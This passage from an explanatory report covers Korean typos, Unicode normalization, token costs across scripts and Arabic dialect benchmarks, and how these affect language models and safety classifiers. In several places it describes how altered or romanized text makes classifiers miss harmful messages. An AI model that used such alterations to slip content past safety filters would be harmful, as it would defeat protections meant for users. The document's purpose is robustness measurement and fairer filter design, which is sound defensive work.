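At the highest rate, accuracy fell by up to 10.0 points for EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a Korean–English model, and by up to 7.0 for Qwen3-4B. EXAONE answered 47.2 percent of the original questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so a loss of 10 points removes almost half of its advantage. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE lost more than the 2.4-billion one when letters were out of order. Two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, also lost more from letter errors than from missing spaces.

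Repeating a letter did the least damage of the four letter errors. It looks odd but leaves the original syllable intact. Dropping a final consonant did two to four times as much damage, even though it leaves ordinary syllables. Losing or changing a letter therefore seems to matter more than how unfamiliar the text looks. Missing spaces did almost no harm. They did more in the KOTOX tests of HateBERT, perhaps because HateBERT is an English model.

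Correcting the text first did not work reliably. KoGEC, a model that corrects Korean grammar and spelling, repaired some loose letters but often left typos that formed valid syllables. When a question contained many errors, KoGEC could rewrite it fluently with a different meaning. For example, it shortened "accounting information" to "information", removing the subject of the question. Running KoGEC first on exam questions with neighbouring-key typos lowered all four models' accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points. On mathematics problems, it sometimes returned nothing or repeated itself endlessly, even when the original contained no typos.

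Warning the models about possible typos raised or lowered their accuracy on the exam questions by at most 1.3 points. On math problems without typos, it cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 34.0 to 18.0 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step helped more consistently but made their answers much longer.

### A probe for typos

To avoid long reasoning on every question, Lee and Lee trained a probe to detect typos. They compared average activations for clean and misspelled questions and chose the layer where the two groups were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. The training questions came from a separate general-knowledge test with only 176 items.

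To check that the probe had learned more than particular error patterns, it was trained on three kinds of letter error and tested on the fourth. The average AUROC ranged from 0.905 to 0.943 across the four models. Letters out of order were the easiest to detect (0.971 to 0.990) and missing final consonants the hardest (0.843 to 0.922). Misspelled questions shifted the activations in their own direction whether or not the model answered correctly, so the probe was not simply detecting questions that the model would get wrong.

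The probe detected misspelled questions less reliably when typos were rare. At the lowest of the five typo rates, AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.85, so the probe would wrongly rank a clean question above a misspelled one in 15 to 21 percent of pairs. AUROC was at least 0.98 at the highest rate.

The researchers then used step-by-step reasoning on a question only if the probe's score passed a threshold. The figures below are for EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, again averaged over the five rates.

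| Method | No typos | Letters out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 47.2% | 41.4% |
| Reasoning for every question | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning only when the probe detects a typo | 47.2% | 44.7% |

Across the four models, selective reasoning shortened the output by about 37 percent compared with reasoning every time. Qwen3-4B gained much less, rising from 46.4 to 47.3 percent when letters were out of order. At the lightest typo rate, three of the four models did no better when the probe chose which questions to reason about than when the same number were chosen at random. At the heaviest rate, the probe's selection was better by 0.8 to 2.3 points.

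A safety filter could use the same design, with a fast classifier for most messages and a slower, better one for those that appear to contain altered text. This could catch some harmful messages that the fast classifier misreads and confidently labels harmless. But the study measured exam accuracy, not harm detection, so the size of any safety benefit is unknown.

### The risk to careless typists

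The five kinds of typo are also ordinary mistakes. Lee and Lee found that they covered 96.2 percent of the 729,755 errors in a Korean collection of keyboard and voice input. Among the keyboard errors, 39.5 percent involved a wrong letter, 19.6 percent a missing final consonant, and 16.8 percent a repeated or misplaced letter. A typo detector would therefore flag people who type quickly, are learning Korean, or have difficulty using a keyboard.

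Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful and 2,000 contain typos. Typos are equally common in harmful and harmless messages. A probe that flags 80 percent of messages with typos and 10 percent of the rest would flag 1,600 + 800 = 2,400 messages. Only 24 of those, or 1 percent, would be harmful, which is the same rate as among all messages. Blocking every flagged message would stop 2,376 harmless ones.

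Sending flagged messages to a second classifier does much less harm, but it can still treat careless typists worse. If the fast classifier wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless messages and the slower one 5 percent, the result is as follows:

- **Harmless messages with typos:** 80 percent go to the slower classifier, so the service wrongly blocks 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 percent.
- **Harmless messages without typos:** 10 percent go to the slower classifier, so the service wrongly blocks 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 percent.

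Careless typists would be wrongly blocked almost twice as often. To prevent this, the service could set the slower classifier's threshold so that its false-alarm rate on messages with typos is no higher than the fast classifier's rate on messages without them.

A typo probe may also react to unfamiliar topics. Lee and Lee report no false-alarm rate for clean text, but their accuracy figures give some indication. When Qwen3-4B answered mathematics problems without typos, reasoning every time raised its accuracy by 8.2 points. Selective reasoning raised it by 3.7 points, or 45 percent as much, so the probe had probably mistaken a large share of the clean problems for misspelled ones. On the exam questions, selective reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with 3.2 for reasoning every time, which suggests far fewer false alarms. Korean chat is very different from exam questions,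 and a probe trained on exam questions might treat ㅋㅋㅋ as a typing error. A developer would need to set the threshold using ordinary chat messages, including typed laughter and common abbreviations.

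## Are some writing systems more exposed than others?

Hangul blocks can be split into letters, Chinese characters have convincing look-alikes, and many Hindi speakers type in a second script. The published tests of classifiers on such altered text use different content, classifiers and measures, so they can't be used to rank writing systems by how badly classifiers do. It is easier to compare how computers encode each script and how many tokens a sentence takes, but neither is much help in predicting how many harmful messages a classifier will miss.

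### Vowel signs, widths and optional marks

In Devanagari, the syllable कि (*ki*) looks like one character but consists of two code points, क and the vowel sign ि. Unlike a Hangul block, the whole syllable has no code point of its own, so NFC leaves it as two code points. Bangla syllables work the same way. Kim found that Qwen3's tokenizer split 99.89 percent of such multi-part characters, although most of the 22 languages in the test were chosen because the tokenizer fragments them heavily.

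Normalization permanently splits some Devanagari letters. The letter क़ (*qa*) has its own code point, but the Unicode Consortium lists it as an exception, so every normalization form turns it into क plus a dot. This doesn't harm string matching, because both encodings end up the same.

Some tokenizers also break up words in Indic scripts. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, point out that GPT-2's rule for dividing text into chunks treats Indic vowel signs as non-letters. The rule splits हिन्दी ("Hindi") into six one-character chunks, and no token can span two chunks.

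Japanese has two syllable scripts, hiragana and katakana. A small mark changes カ (*ka*) into ガ (*ga*). Unicode can store ガ as one character or as カ plus the mark, and NFC converts the second form into the first. Katakana also comes in two widths, because early Japanese computers used letters half the normal width. Half-width *ga* is always two characters, ｶ and ﾞ. NFC doesn't change them, but NFKC turns them into the full-width ガ. No normalization form merges 猫, ねこ and ネコ, which are three common ways to write "cat".

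In Arabic and Farsi, writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels. Without them, the Farsi word کرم can be read as *kerm* ("worm") or *kerem* ("cream"). Each mark is a separate code point. Normalization puts the marks in a fixed order but can't add missing ones, so the marked and unmarked spellings of a word are still different inputs.

Even carefully collected data uses these marks inconsistently. *Open Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Classical and Modern Standard Arabic* (2025) describes a speech collection in which some transcripts have all the marks and others have none. *DeformAr* (2025), a study of how models find names in Arabic text, examines a sentence in which a missing mark and a split in the word for "Catalan" both added ambiguity. The model tended to label unclear words as non-names. A safety classifier with the same tendency would label them as harmless.

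Latin letters with accents are simpler. NFC gives é and every Vietnamese letter a single code point. A few combinations in other languages have no single code point, so Yoruba ẹ́, for example, remains ẹ plus an accent. In Chinese, the visible parts of a character aren't encoded as parts. 力 and 口 are separate characters, so normalization can't join them into 加. Normalization also keeps simplified and traditional characters apart, such as 国 and 國 ("country").

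The table compares the scripts. Its token counts come from *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026), which ran 1,997 professionally translated news sentences through Qwen2.5's tokenizer. The English sentences averaged 27 tokens.

| Script | Separately encoded parts | Does normalization reunite them? | Second script in daily use | Example | Tokens per sentence |
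|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangul | Letters (jamo) | NFC: conjoining jamo. NFKC: only some loose jamo | Rarely | Conjoining ㄱ + ㅏ → 가 | 46 |
| Chinese characters | None | No | Simplified and traditional forms; pinyin mainly for typing | 力口 stays 力口 | 27 |
| Arabic script | Vowel marks | No, but NFKC merges variant letter shapes | Latin letters in informal messages | ﻋ → ع (NFKC) | 44 (Arabic) |
| Devanagari | Vowel signs and dots | Only a few | Latin letters, very common | क़ → क + dot | 121 (Hindi) |
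| Bangla | Vowel signs and dots | Only a few | Latin letters, very common online | কী stays ক + ী | 131 |
| Japanese kana | Voicing marks | NFC: full-width. NFKC: half-width too | Chinese characters, in most sentences | ｶ + ﾞ → ガ (NFKC) | 38 |
| Latin with diacritics | Accents | NFC: nearly all | Seldom, but many people omit accents | C + cedilla → Ç | 38 (Vietnamese) |

The Chinese example is from Wang and colleagues, and the Bangla example is from a prompt in *BanglaShield*. The other examples follow the Unicode Consortium's rules. The Japanese token count is for ordinary text, which mixes kana with Chinese characters.

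Different scripts need different precautions. A service with Japanese users can use NFKC normalization to remove differences between full-width and half-width characters. Normalization helps much less with Hindi and Bangla, because the bigger change is people writing them in Latin letters.

### What a sentence costs in tokens

With Qwen2.5, a Hindi sentence takes more than four times as many tokens as its English original. The ratio depends on the tokenizer as well as the script. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured the *token premium*, the number of tokens in a translation divided by the number in the English text, for several tokenizers of widely used models.

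| Language | Gemma 3 | OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5) | Tekken | Llama 3 | DeepSeek | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.34 | 1.61 | 1.84 | 2.63 | 2.90 | 4.56 |
| Arabic | 1.52 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 1.66 |
| French | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Khmer | 2.43 | 3.24 | 14.32 | 8.50 | 6.46 | 6.27 |

Hindi has a high token premium over English with Qwen3, but with Gemma 3 its premium is slightly lower than that of French. Premiums can also hide differences in absolute token counts. The newest Anthropic tokenizer in the study had a French premium of 1.45, within the range of the others, but it split the English text into 84,000 tokens, while the others produced 52,000 to 54,000.

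Tokenization premiums have fallen sharply for several languages. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compared the GPT-4 and GPT-4o tokenizers and found that the premium fell from 4.83 to 1.59 for Hindi, from 4.43 to 1.68 for Urdu and from 5.89 to 1.72 for Bangla. OpenAI's tokenizers have improved less for Amharic. According to *The African Language Tax*, Amharic still needs 7.36 times as many tokens as English with GPT-5's tokenizer, compared with 2.47 times with Gemma 4's.

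Languages that share a script can have very different tokenization premiums. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* measured three languages in the Bangla script with GPT-4o's tokenizer and found premiums of 1.72 for Bangla, 2.00 for Assamese and 3.07 for Meitei. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yoruba had the highest GPT-4o premium of the languages tested, above Hindi and Arabic, even though it uses Latin letters.

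The number of extra tokens needed for a second script also depends on the tokenizer. For most of the South Asian languages in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, romanized text took about as many tokens as native script with GPT-4o's tokenizer. With the tokenizer of Sarvam-30B, an Indian model, it took 9 to 37 percent more in ten of eleven Indian languages. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) shows how such a gap can develop as a vocabulary grows. With an ordinary byte-level BPE vocabulary of 16,000 tokens, a sentence took about 70 tokens in either Arabic script or Latin letters. With 256,000 tokens, it took 41 in Arabic script and 58 in Latin letters. The larger vocabulary apparently contained many more Arabic words in their usual script than in romanized form.

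A tokenizer's designers can reduce the number of tokens it needs for almost any language, but at a fixed vocabulary size, other languages will then need more. Arimbur and colleagues tripled the training text in 44 languages for which a tokenizer needed more tokens than GPT-4o's, then retrained it. The retrained tokenizer needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's for 33 more languages, but it lost this advantage for eight others, including Korean.

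Unnormalized text may distort some of the published comparisons. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) reports a Vietnamese premium of 3.56 for GPT-4o's tokenizer, while Churchill and Skiena report 1.50. The two studies' figures for Hindi and Bangla are almost identical. A possible reason for the Vietnamese gap is that Câmara's text stores accents as separate code points. Qwen's tokenizer applies NFC, which would combine them with their letters, and its Vietnamese premium in *Inherited Weights* is only 1.47. Serval avoided the problem by normalizing all texts first.

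However, a high token count doesn't predict misses. PolyGuard missed far more unsafe prompts in romanized Bangla than in Bangla script, although the romanized prompts were probably shorter in tokens.

### One script, six varieties of Arabic

If the script determined how well a classifier works, results should be similar for everyone who writes in it. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this on unaltered Arabic text in *ArabicDialectSafety*. Their 24,051 prompts, written by annotators rather than translated, cover five dialects and Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. The researchers then fine-tuned MARBERTv2, a model already trained on about a billion Arabic tweets.

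| Variety | Test prompts | F1, safe or unsafe | F1, type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 2,328 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 1,030 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Egyptian | 438 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Palestinian | 348 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Algerian | 193 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Moroccan | 469 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Across all varieties, the classifier missed 79 unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 64 safe ones. Based on the dataset's makeup, those are about 2 percent of the unsafe prompts and about 7 percent of the safe ones. Giving the classifier each prompt's dialect did not change its overall F1 of 0.95 for labeling prompts safe or unsafe. A much simpler classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences reached 0.93, so familiar wording was enough to sort most of the prompts.

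Moroccan Arabic stands out, but its test was harder than some of the others. The safe Moroccan prompts concern self-harm, violence and harassment, which are also topics of unsafe prompts. All the safe Algerian and Palestinian prompts concern adult content and none of the unsafe ones do, so a classifier could tell them apart by topic alone.

Modern Standard Arabic is a better comparison because its safe prompts cover the same three topics as the Moroccan ones. The gap between the two varieties is still 11 points. Zaghouani and colleagues attribute Moroccan Arabic's low score to a shortage of North African Arabic in the text that models first learn from. This explanation is plausible and fits the exposure view.

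The Moroccan score of 0.69 for type of harm may understate the classifier's performance. The classifier chose the right category for 81 percent of both Moroccan and Algerian prompts, but the dataset has no Moroccan prompts about adult content. If the score counts that empty category as a zero, an average of 0.80 over six categories becomes 0.69 over seven.

The researchers also had seven chat models answer 500 of the prompts. GPT-5.2 rated between 0.2 and 4.6 percent of the answers unsafe, though it tended to flag too few. The benchmark has no separate results for Arabic in Latin letters or for text with added vowel marks, so it shows how much dialect can matter within one script but not how much altered writing would add to that effect.

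### What a fair ranking would need

A fair ranking of writing systems would start with the same content in every language. KOTOX contains Korean insults, while SinoGlyphBench contains Chinese messages that include threats and attacks on groups. One kind of content might be easier for a classifier to recognize than the other, whatever the script. Translating one set of prompts into every language would help, if native speakers checked that each translation was as harmful as the original.

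The altered text should also be equally readable in each language. The Chinese annotators read single characters and the Korean readers whole sentences, so nobody can tell from their results which text was easier to read. Researchers could adjust the amount of alteration until native readers of each language recovered, say, 95 percent of the words that make a message harmful.

The same alterations cannot be applied to every writing system. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a multilingual safety classifier, was trained on text altered in 31 ways, 11 of which work only in Latin script. Changing capitalization, for instance, is impossible in Hindi or Korean, whose scripts have no capital letters.

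Accuracy on standard text has to be similar too. XLM-R had an F1 of 95 on standard Korean, but the models in the Chinese test labelled only about half of the original messages correctly, so they had fewer correct labels to lose. A team could choose classifiers and thresholds that give the same error rates on standard text in every language, such as a 20 percent miss rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

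Finally, every result has to use the same metric. XLM-R's F1 fell by 41 points on altered Korean, and the average miss rate rose by 6.1 points on altered Chinese. The difference between those numbers says nothing about Hangul and Chinese characters. In a hypothetical test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, the same 41-point fall in F1 could come about in several ways:

| Result | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | F1 | Rise in miss rate |
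|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard text | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | – |
| Altered text, more misses only | 39 | 5 | 0.54 | 56 points |
| Altered text, equal numbers of both errors | 54 | 46 | 0.54 | 41 points |
| Altered text, mostly false alarms | 74 | 100 | 0.54 | 21 points |

Converting the Chinese result to F1 requires a guess, because Wang and colleagues don't report the starting miss rate. If the models began with miss and false-alarm rates of 10 percent on a balanced test, the published increases of 6.1 and 4.7 points would lower F1 by between 5 and 6 points. That is far less than the 41-point gap on Korean, which is itself uncertain, but the difference may not come from the script. After training on altered text, XLM-R's gap on Korean was only 7 points, with the same script and tokenizer.

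### Comparisons that do hold

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems. The clearest is in *BanglaShield*, which compares Bangla script with romanized Bangla and changes only the script. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) compares six written forms of Bangla in a similar way, and checks whether models stay safe on harmful requests and useful on harmless ones.

KOTOX can be used to compare training on standard Korean with training on altered Korean. Lee and colleagues deliberately limited it to Korean, so its rules can't be used to measure another script. SinoGlyphBench can be used to compare kinds of alteration, but only in Chinese.

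Altıntaş and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison across scripts. They trained models on equal amounts of Chinese and Farsi and tested them on the same translated questions. Romanization lowered accuracy slightly more in Chinese than in Farsi, but it changed the two languages differently, since pinyin without tone marks loses information while romanized Farsi usually adds the short vowels.

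*'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* compares Urdu script with Roman Urdu in a single study, but this comparison is less reliable because the messages in the two scripts came from different datasets.
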